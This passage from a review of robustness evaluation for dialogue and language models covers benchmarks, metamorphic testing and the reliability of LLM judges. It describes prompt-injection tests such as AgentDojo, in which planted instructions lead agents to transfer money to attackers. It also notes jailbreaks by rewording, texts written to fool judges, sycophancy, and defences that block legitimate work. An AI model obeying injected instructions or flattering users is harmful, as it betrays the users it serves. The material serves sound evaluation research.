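Researchers could also limit the attacker. Rando and colleagues mention attacks that may only add a prefix of fixed length or change a sentence by a bounded amount. If the limit is tight enough, researchers can find the exact worst case. For example, "What is the capital of Iran?" has 22 letters, so an attacker who may replace one of them with another letter has 22 × 25 = 550 options. A program can try them all and count how many stop the model from answering "Tehran". If the attacker may replace two letters, there are about 144,000 options.

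Replacing one letter in "What is the capital of Iran?" can produce 550 altered questions. One of them is "What is the capital of Iraq?", for which "Tehran" is wrong. Allowing only one replacement makes the search finite, but the evaluator still needs a correct answer for each altered question.

The history of image research is a reason for caution. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed defences against small pixel changes. Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce these changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solutions would also work elsewhere. Well over fifty papers had since adopted roughly the same rules, many of them giving security as a motivation.

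Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid automatic detection, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker may not need to change anything, since a classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary images will eventually misclassify one. Many defences increased the error rate on ordinary images, which made this simplest attack more effective.

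Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes carried over to larger ones. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. It failed completely when they changed the background by any amount but left the digits readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model.

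The toy problem remains unsolved after more than a decade. By 2018, tests had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had claimed, and Schwinn and colleagues put the number of broken defences at over 50. This is a serious objection to choosing another toy problem, but exact rules also helped others show that those claims were wrong. A false claim about a vaguely defined harm could go undetected much longer. The image research is therefore better evidence against treating a solution to a toy problem as real security than against exact measurement.

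Goodfellow partly disagreed with his co-authors. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, he said that research on small changes can be useful basic science and may have implications for security later. An unlimited attacker can also use small changes, so a model that fails under them can't be secure against that attacker, although a model that withstands them may still fail under larger changes.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the recent shift can be seen more favourably. Researchers may be studying unlimited attacks on language models because they have finally turned to the real problem, in which case we should expect slow progress.

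### Agents that change a test environment

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails or make payments. Its actions leave a record that a program can check. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to test prompt injection in four simulated environments: an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The *state* of each environment is its stored data, such as emails, calendar entries and payments.

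Each test combines a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's instruction appears in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task. Two programs then decide the outcome, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal. Each takes the agent's final text and the state before and after the run, and returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

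Suppose a user tells an agent to accept a dinner invitation and add it to the calendar if Friday is free, and Friday is free. A program can check for the new calendar entry. Whether the agent writes "Yes, I'm free" or "Sure, Friday works" doesn't affect this check, so perturbation A causes no false alarm. If perturbation B lowers the chance of a correct entry from 0.70 to 0.52, the agent makes more errors.

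These are errors because the instruction and the empty calendar together determine what the agent should do. If the user had only asked for advice about whether to go, the calendar would stay the same and the program would have nothing to check. Some AgentDojo tasks do require a text answer, such as saying how many appointments the user has on a certain day and summarizing them. The program then has to check the wording of the answer as well as the state.

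The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task and a goal. The table gives results for four models from 2024, all long superseded.

| Model | User's task solved, no attack | User's task solved, under attack | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

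Command R+ looks the safest, but it solved only a quarter of the ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they try to follow them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control in AgentDojo, in which the agent is given the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

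The yes-or-no check also ignores partial success. In one case, the attacker wanted the model to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both but often did one, which the benchmark counted as a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that a transfer to the wrong account doesn't count as a successful attack either, even if the agent was trying to obey the attacker. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, for such coarse criteria.

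A cautious agent can also get a perfect score without recognising any attack. In *Render Before Reading*, the attacks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. The experiments therefore used instructions to act without asking for clarification.

AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. A later version of AgentDojo has 949 combinations, and all the new ones are in the office setting. Rando and colleagues consider this kind of test more rigorous than tests that use a model as judge, but note that adding tasks takes substantial resources and that the environments are only simulations.

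Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn* as a successor to AgentDojo because they thought the original tasks were too easy to defend. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading new information. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan or ignore every instruction in the data. But real websites contain many helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying.

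AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 combinations, and every task requires new planning and includes a helpful instruction. It tested nine defences that had done well on earlier benchmarks and reports that none was acceptable for real use. Some let too many attacks through, and others stopped the agent from doing its work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that scores against a fixed set of attacks often overstate how robust a defence is. Even when the check on the state is exact, the choice of tasks and attacks can make the result misleading.

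### From a narrow test to open conversation

If the scoring is correct, a failure on one of these tasks is strong evidence of a real weakness and refutes any claim that the model handles that kind of input reliably. A success supports a much weaker claim. If an agent resisted attacks in all 949 combinations, a standard calculation would put its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming that the cases were independent and drawn at random from those the agent will meet. Neither assumption holds, because the combinations reuse the same tasks and goals, and a real attacker chooses whichever input works.

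Schwinn and colleagues take this objection to their own proposal seriously. They cite work in which putting a harmful request in the past tense, or wording it politely, was enough to get past the safeguards of most leading models of the time. People found these weaknesses, which automatic attacks had missed. Those models could have scored well on a benchmark restricted to an automatic attack on a convenient target.

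Researchers could test whether a narrow score predicts how models behave in conversation by measuring the same models on both. If models that resist typing errors in factual questions also give more consistent advice, the narrow test is a useful predictor. Someone would still have to decide what counts as consistent advice and whether consistency is desirable. A model might answer all 550 versions of the question about Iran correctly and still recommend the film to one user but advise against it to another who words the question differently. The test on capital cities doesn't show whether that difference is a mistake.

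## Whether a good reply should stay the same when the input changes

If a model recommends a film to one user and advises another against it, it has made a mistake only if their questions called for the same recommendation. Divergence, adversarial gain and tests for a shift in meaning all treat a changed reply as suspect, while a definition based on unacceptable outputs doesn't consider whether the reply changed. But sometimes a single word should change the reply, as when "free" is replaced with "busy" in a question about Friday. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, none of these definitions counts that as a mistake.

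### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A model is *over-sensitive* if its reply changes when it should stay the same, and *over-stable* if its reply stays the same when it should change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines over-stability for image classifiers as a case where two images have different correct labels, O(x) ≠ O(x'), but the classifier gives both the same output, f(x) = f(x').

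A model that answers every message with "I don't know" is useless, but it passes any test of whether its reply changes when the input does. It would probably also pass a test for unacceptable replies, since few developers would count "I don't know" as one.

Defences that make a model less sensitive to input changes can also make it miss changes that should affect its output. Tramèr and colleagues found that such defences made image classifiers less accurate on images altered in ways that should change the label.

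### Niu and Bansal's experiments

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue models for both faults. Two of the models, VHRED and Reranking-RL, wrote replies to messages from the Ubuntu technical support chat. VHRED had ranked stored comments in the 2017 dialogue experiment, and Reranking-RL had extra training to avoid dull replies that would suit any message.

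Five kinds of edit should not have changed the reply: swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words such as "the", replacing phrases with paraphrases from a list, paraphrasing whole messages with a neural network, and adding grammar errors. Two other kinds should have changed it: negating a verb, which turned "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee", and replacing a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall".

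Niu and Bansal compared each reply with the recorded reply to the original message. They calculated one F1 score for technical verbs, such as "download", and another for technical nouns, such as "root". If an edit should not change the reply, a fall in either score means the attack worked. They reversed this test for negations and antonyms, where a score that stays level suggests the model is still answering the original message.

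The table gives VHRED's verb scores out of 100. VHRED scored 5.94 on unaltered messages. The last column gives the cosine similarity between its replies to the original and altered messages, before any extra training.

| Edit | Score before extra training | Score after training on that edit | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 6.10 | 6.47 | 0.71 |
| Dropped common words | 5.49 | 6.23 | 0.50 |
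| Listed paraphrases | 5.38 | 6.39 | 0.58 |
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25 | 5.89 | 0.40 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 0.58 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 0.69 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 0.66 |

Every edit of the first kind except swapping words lowered VHRED's scores significantly. Negations and antonyms did not, so Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored them. The similarities cast doubt on this, because negation changed the replies about as much as swapping words did. The scores were about 6 out of 100, so most replies already had little in common with the recorded one and could change completely without lowering the average. The similarities do support a related criticism, that both models changed their replies more after paraphrases and grammar errors than after negations, when they should have changed them less.

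To reduce over-sensitivity, Niu and Bansal trained the models further on altered messages paired with the recorded replies. This raised VHRED's scores on altered messages and mostly raised them on ordinary ones. Training on all five kinds of edit at once raised VHRED's verb score on ordinary messages to 6.74. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's reply 49 times and the original model's 28 times.

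For negations and antonyms, the recorded reply is an example of what to avoid. Niu and Bansal therefore added a penalty to the usual training objective:

max(0, M + log P(t | x') − log P(t | x)).

Here t is the old reply and M is 0.1. The penalty disappears once the old reply is about 10% more probable after the original message than after the altered one. After this training, VHRED's verb score fell from 6.06 to 5.01 on negated messages, where a lower score is better.

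The penalty discourages the old reply without favouring any particular new one. In one example, the edit changes a suggestion to reinstall a program that starts the computer into "don't reinstall". VHRED had given the same reply to both versions, but after the training it answered the altered one by saying twice that it didn't know how to do that. That reply contains none of the expected technical words, so it scores 0 and looks ideally sensitive. Niu and Bansal ask only that the reply be different, and suggest "Sorry, I cannot help with that" as suitable. Some of the new replies were better. Reranking-RL had advised using a USB drive in response to both versions of a message about an SD card, but after the training it answered the altered one with "then it's not mounted".

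The combined training used only the edits that should not change the reply, so the experiments don't show whether one model can learn to ignore some edits and respond to others.

Niu and Bansal found the clearest over-stability in a third model, DynoNet. Two copies of it each have a private list of entries and chat to find the one entry they share. They normally succeed 94% of the time. None of the edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models had any effect. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names from the lists with a random one, the success rate was still 95%, so DynoNet withstood paraphrases because its success didn't depend on the other words.

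### Edits that are hard to classify

These tests require someone to know which edits should change the reply. The generated paraphrases lowered VHRED's score the most, but some also changed the message. One turned "thanks, any idea on options to fix?" into "you do n't know about options to fix ?", which drops the thanks and sounds like a reproach. Another removed the name of the package the user was supposed to download. People rated the paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 on average, so part of the drop in score may have come from VHRED responding reasonably to a different message.

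A change in the input's tone can justify a change in the reply's tone without justifying a different decision. If an invitation is reworded as "So are you coming on Friday or what?", the model might reasonably add an apology, but its answer about whether it is free shouldn't change. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, warns that the level of formality alone can change a model's response. An evaluator should therefore specify which part of the reply has to stay the same.

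A misspelling can form another word. Changing one letter turns "I can now come on Friday" into "I can not come on Friday". The sender may have meant "now", but the reader can't know that, so a good reply would accept the refusal or ask what the sender meant. The right reply depends on how a reader would understand the altered text, even if a program produced it by imitating typing errors.

Negation is no more reliable as a sign that the answer should change. "Aren't you free on Friday?" is negated but calls for the same answer as "Are you free on Friday?". *LOGicalThought* (2025) avoids this problem by using formal statements, where adding one negation must reverse the label and adding a double negation must preserve it. In conversation, the altered words may not matter to the reply. One of Niu and Bansal's antonym edits changed a remark about computer memory from "You have it to be used"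 to "You refuse it to be used". VHRED replied "you have a lot of RAM" to both, which suits them about equally well.

### Matters of taste

Some questions have more than one acceptable answer. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that paraphrases "should invoke similar responses", and gave two questions about the film Mad Max as an example where they did not. When asked "Did you like Mad Max the movie?", the system called the film "okay and very decent" but said it disliked the second half. When asked "How did you find Max Mad the movie?", with the title reversed, it called the film one of its favourites of all time.

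Either opinion is acceptable on its own, and a representative sample of Reddit comments about the film would include both. Two users who each received a different one would have no reason to complain, but a user who received both in one conversation could reasonably object, as could a developer who had given the chatbot a fixed personality. A changed opinion is a failure only if the system is supposed to speak as one person with settled views.

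The second reply also gets the plot of Mad Max wrong, praising the film's portrayal of a mother who learns that her son is a sociopath. An evaluator can detect this error without seeing the first reply, so it is stronger evidence of a failure than the change of opinion.

A change of opinion also matters when researchers want to know what views a model has. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Each answer may be defensible, but the labels have no bearing on the dilemma. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about these models' moral judgements don't hold.

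Whether a model should change its answer in response to an argument depends on the question. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a question correctly. The models abandoned the correct answer in 20.9% to 80.8% of cases, depending on the subject. These are failures because the questions have known answers. On a matter of opinion, such as whether a film is good, it would be sensible for a model to change its mind after a good argument.

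### Required relations between replies

An evaluator can cover both directions by stating how the replies to each pair of inputs must be related. Software testers have used this idea, called *metamorphic testing*, since 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know a number's square still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square.

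Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule for two inputs as

R_in(x, x') ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x')).

If two inputs have the stated relation, their outputs must have a corresponding one. For dialogue, an evaluator can require the same answer, require the opposite answer, or impose no constraint. A pair of replies that breaks the requirement is a failure. An over-sensitive model gives different answers when the same answer is required, and an over-stable model doesn't give the opposite answer when it is required. A model that always says "I don't know" fails when the opposite answer is required. So does a model that has learned to say "I don't know" after every negation, although the latter would pass Niu and Bansal's test.

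The table applies the definition to the question "Are you free for dinner on Friday?".

| Altered question | Required relation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with a typing error | Same answer | Accepting one and declining the other |
| "Are you busy on Friday evening?" | Opposite answer | Saying yes to both or no to both |
| "Are you free for dinner on Saturday?" | No constraint | None |

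Changing "Friday" to "Saturday" places no constraint on whether the reply should change, because a person may be free on both days, one or neither. Suppose the model accepts for Friday with probability 0.70 and for Saturday with probability 0.20. This shift of 50 percentage points is larger than the 18 points under perturbation B, so a stability measure would rate the change of day as the worse attack, but under the definition by relations only B can be a failure.

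The constraint changes if the prompt includes a calendar in which only Friday is free. The two answers must then be opposite, but the evaluator already knows both and could check each separately. A relation between answers is more useful when the evaluator doesn't know the correct answers. For example, if the model has said it can manage only one evening that weekend, it must not accept both invitations, whichever evening it prefers.

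When a model samples its replies, the same question asked twice can get opposite answers, so it is better to compare probabilities than single replies. If two inputs should get the same answer, the evaluator might allow the chance of acceptance to differ by at most 0.10. If they should get opposite answers, the two chances of a yes should add up to roughly 1.

Relations can also reveal faults in matters of judgement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a set of measures for *social sycophancy*, a model's tendency to protect a user's self-image too much. One measure used posts asking a Reddit forum whether the poster had behaved badly. On average, models approved of the behaviour in 42% of the cases where the forum had condemned it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes another measure, which doesn't need a verdict like the forum's. It gives a model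 each side's account of the same conflict. If the model tells both people that they are in the right and the other is in the wrong, its judgements are inconsistent, whoever was to blame.

### Tests on large language models

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since replaced. In 561,267 tests, the outputs broke the required relation 18% of the time on average. The rate was 19% for replacing words with synonyms, which should preserve the answer, and 27% for adding a negation, which should change it.

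The violation rate was highest, at 80%, when the test swapped two people or things in an asymmetrical relation. If the model labels the first as the parent of the second, its answer after the swap should be "child". Some of these violations may be false alarms, because two people can be related in several ways and the model may correctly name a different relation each time.

Satisfying a relation doesn't make an answer correct. In about 27% of all tests, the outputs satisfied the relation although the answer to the original input was wrong, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input.

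*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested over-stability in newer models. Each question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", was paired with a negated version, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer. When models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer for the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

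Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues trace this to negation sometimes suppressing that answer too weakly inside the model. But few people would ask such a question, and a reader might take "not" for a misspelling of "now". The result is good evidence that models can overlook a negation, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in conversation.

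Overlooking a negation in an instruction can be more serious. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites Elkins and Chun's finding that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested both directions on 50 programming problems with six models. Some edits swapped a key word, such as "max" for "min", while others gradually deleted the problem description. The researchers ran each resulting program on the tests for the original problem. Only 54% of the programs failed those tests after a word swap, so the models often seem to have solved the original problem anyway. The 54% probably overstates how often the models responded to the swap, because any broken program counts as a response, and 8% to 15% of programs failed before any edit.

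After 90% of the description was deleted, 85% of the programs still passed. It is unclear whether this is good. Ismailov and Asanova describe the deletions as harmless noise that a model should ignore or ask about, but in their summary of the results they write that the models were "robust to noise when they should fail". The function's name usually remained and hinted at the task, so a model could often guess. Before counting failures, the evaluator has to decide whether a model should guess or ask.

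Sometimes a change to the input means that a model should decline to answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, including some where declining is the right reply. A model that always declines would still fail the ordinary problems. The stronger models handled harmless changes of wording well. Models reliably declined when essential information was missing, but not when the problem rested on an impossible premise.

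### The cost of writing relations

Someone has to write the relations, but Terragni argues that this takes little effort, because a rule such as "a paraphrase keeps the answer" is written once and can then produce millions of tests without labels. However, a general rule is wrong for some pairs. When Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. In other false alarms, both outputs were acceptable but the program comparing them treated them as different. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

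Checking individual pairs is more accurate but much slower. *Brittlebench* (2026) counts an edit as harmless if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to answer the question. For the riskiest edits, three experts checked 35 examples for each combination of edit and benchmark. They could do this because every question had an expected answer. An open question has no expected answer, so the evaluator has to decide what the two replies must have in common.

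Existing collections of relations are of limited use for conversation. Only 12 of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues found came from work on dialogue systems, and most of those only require the reply to stay equivalent. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* describes newer work that defines relations over whole conversation histories.

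Automatic attacks make false alarms more likely, because a program that searches for violations will also find the pairs for which the rule is wrong, such as those where a misspelling forms another word. A person should therefore check the pairs the search returns, even if checking every pair in advance would take too long.

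## Whether the measure of meaning can be trusted under attack

A person who reviews the pairs that a search returns is also reviewing the measure that picked them. Unless failure is defined by token probabilities or exact checks, a judge, either a person or a model, must decide whether two texts mean the same thing or whether a reply is harmful. The judge replaces the missing oracle but can be wrong, so a recorded failure may be the judge's mistake rather than the dialogue model's.

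### Embeddings and shared words

A program that compares embeddings usually treats two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so this test can accept a reversed instruction and reject a restated one. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed system meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changes an instruction's meaning. One rewrite replaced "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" with an instruction to administer the drug. The two instructions had a similarity of 0.9608, and the system raised an alarm only below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, none of which scored below 0.832. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026)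 describes two nearly identical sentences about research grants whose similarity rose from 0.96 to 0.98 when one was negated.

Swapped roles are another hard case. "The tiger bites the snake" has exactly the same words as "The snake bites the tiger", while "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", a correct paraphrase of the second sentence, shares hardly any of them. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes such swaps, along with negations and other edits, to test embedding models. Two annotators checked 200 of the edited sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

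Embeddings carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two best of nine encoder set-ups separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the two texts shared, so no single threshold worked well. The study had one annotator and only ten pairs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

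In the dinner example, an embedding model could easily put "Yes, I'm free on Friday" closer to "No, I'm not free on Friday" than to "Sure, that works for me". An evaluator who relied on it would miss a refusal and record a harmless rewording as a failure. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) recommends entailment models or language-model judges instead, because embeddings don't distinguish similar texts from equivalent ones.

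### Entailment models and context

An entailment model should handle negation better, since contradiction is one of its labels. In Frias's audit, one such model reached an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of rewrites but only 0.533, close to chance, on a set written in a separate session.

Extra detail causes a different error, as it did with the reply about bringing wine. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a model that gave several answers to a question about the capital of Australia. Nearly all named Canberra, but some added invented facts about its region or history, so the measured uncertainty was close to its maximum. Comparing only a short answer extracted from each reply solved the problem, but in open conversation someone has to decide which part of the reply to extract.

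Adding the question as context, which was expected to help with short answers, also made the measure less reliable. The entailment model gave low scores even to nearly identical answers because text in that format was unlike its training data. This is a problem for dialogue, where the meaning of a short reply often depends on the question.

Audits of entailment grouping have found both wrong splits, which create false alarms, and wrong merges, which hide real changes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that grouping was 94% accurate, and that most errors split up replies that expressed the same lack of knowledge in different ways. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 merged pairs clearly should not have been merged. That audit looked only at merged pairs, so it could not have found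 wrong splits. Both audits used question answering with short answers, which is probably easier to group than conversation.

### Language-model judges and form

A language-model judge reads the texts along with written instructions and returns a verdict. It can take the question into account and ignore details that don't matter. On ordinary text it can be quite accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

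LLM judges typically favor form over content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges gave more weight to completeness, politeness and formatting than to correctness or safety, and that an apology at the start of a reply could shift their preferences by up to 98%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the length of a reply may also influence the verdict. A long, orderly set of instructions can therefore look harmful to a judge even if none of the instructions work.

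### Second-order adversarial examples

Attacks on text classifiers often use a similarity model to check that an altered input still means the same. Write S(x, x') for the similarity of the two inputs and f for the classifier. The attack counts as successful if

f(x') ≠ f(x) and S(x, x') ≥ ε,

where ε is now a minimum similarity. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that either model may be at fault. If S correctly finds that the meaning is the same, the attack has exposed an error in f. He calls this a *first-order* adversarial example. If the meaning has changed and S fails to detect it, he calls the input a *second-order* adversarial example, because it fools the similarity model.

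In his example, an entailment model is given a sentence saying that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and correctly predicts that it entails "Two men are sitting down". When the second sentence is changed to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly predicts a contradiction instead. The similarity model doesn't detect the change in meaning, so a standard attack would count the new prediction as an error.

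Morris searched directly for second-order examples with a program that replaced words with antonyms from a dictionary. It rejected antonyms that a language model rated much less likely in context, and kept several promising versions at each step. The search succeeded if it changed at least three words while the similarity stayed above ε. For first-order examples, he attacked classifiers by replacing words with synonyms, using the same likelihood check and requiring the similarity model's score to stay high enough.

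He then varied ε and plotted the success rate of the first attack against that of the second. A good similarity model lets through many first-order examples before it lets through many second-order ones. His score, called ACCS, is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. In his illustration, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105/0.21 = 0.5.

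He compared the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which gives each sentence one vector, with BERTScore, which compares the texts word by word. The tests used 100 examples from each of three datasets, with three classifiers per dataset. The table gives the range of scores across the three classifiers.

| Dataset | BERTScore | USE |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.569 to 0.590 | 0.678 to 0.730 |
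| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.290 to 0.407 | 0.423 to 0.511 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.382 to 0.448 | 0.383 to 0.466 |

USE scored higher in all nine comparisons, though once by only 0.001. Morris calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint, which seems too strong for differences of this size. The result was still surprising because BERTScore had agreed better with human ratings of translations. A measure that does well on ordinary text may not do well on text that an attacker has chosen.

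First-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones at any threshold. The two searches used different edits, so this ratio doesn't show that the similarity model causes fewer than a third of an ordinary attack's successes. Morris also cites a human study in which people judged that examples from two well-known attacks preserved the meaning about 65% of the time. On that evidence, roughly a third of the recorded successes may not have been valid.

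The antonym search can also make mistakes. In one of Morris's examples, a review saying that a film may please people who love loud pop songs becomes one saying that it may displease people who hate them. Those two changes partly cancel out, but a third, from "young" to "old", alters the meaning.

The same thing can happen in dialogue. If a similarity model rates "Are you busy for dinner on Friday?" as equivalent to "Are you free for dinner on Friday?", an attack will count the dialogue model's correct change from yes to no as a failure. This is more likely in longer messages, because each word has less effect on the overall similarity. Some attacks therefore compare only a window of about 15 words around each edit.

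### Judges on texts from attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges of harm on the outputs of attacks. The researchers applied five attack methods to four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged outputs as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

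Four other judges were often close to 50% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the rate expected from guessing. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B to the unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time. Changing the threshold didn't help much, since the AUROC of another judge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

The judges might do better than these figures suggest across all outputs, because StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals. The harmless texts that remained were ones that looked harmful to at least one judge. The human raters also scored willingness to comply, not whether the instructions would work, so a judge with a different definition of harm would sometimes disagree with them. But a published attack success rate counts exactly the texts that a judge has flagged, so its reliability depends on the judge's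 accuracy on those texts.

Someone may also write a text to mislead the judge. Maloyan tested this on models that score or compare replies, and counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the result of the comparison. The highest success rate was 73.8%, plus or minus 6.1 points, against the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the five judges. All five are now old, so the rates may differ for current models.

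### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate judge gives misleading results when real failures are rare. Suppose 2% of replies are real failures, and the judge flags 90% of these (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of acceptable replies (its *false-alarm rate*). The table shows the results for 10,000 replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
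| Acceptable replies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge's reported failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Only 180 of the 670 flagged replies, about 27%, are real failures. Improvements are also hard to see, because halving the true rate to 1% lowers the reported rate only to 5.85%.

This gets much worse when an attacker keeps trying until the judge flags something. Suppose the attacker gets 100 independent attempts per request, and a defence cuts the true failure rate per attempt from 2% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one real failure then falls from 87% to 10%, but the chance of at least one flagged reply falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%, so the defence looks almost useless. The defence also reduces the share of flagged replies that are real failures from 27% to less than 2%.

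This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. A search that uses the judge's score as feedback may raise that rate, because the search is rewarded for any high-scoring reply, even when the judge is wrong. If the false-alarm rate among the replies the search finds is 50% and the true failure rate is unchanged, only about 3.5% of the flagged replies are real failures.

The evidence that repeated attempts inflate measured success is stronger than the evidence that feedback does. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one method made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. It appeared to be the best attack against Gemma-3-1B, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. By contrast, in attacks that search step by step, neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently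 as the search went on.

### Auditing and correcting a judge

The most direct remedy is for people to label a random sample of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labelling 200 of the flagged replies in the example would show that about 27% are real failures, with a margin of about 6 percentage points. Estimating how many failures the judge misses requires more labels. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged replies are real failures, so a random sample of 100 would have an 81% chance of containing none. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged replies because of the cost, so it cannot estimate how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

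If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them. Write m for the measured failure rate, t for the sensitivity and w for the false-alarm rate. The estimated true rate is

α = (m − w) / (t − w).

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction from medical screening and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. They tested it on human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

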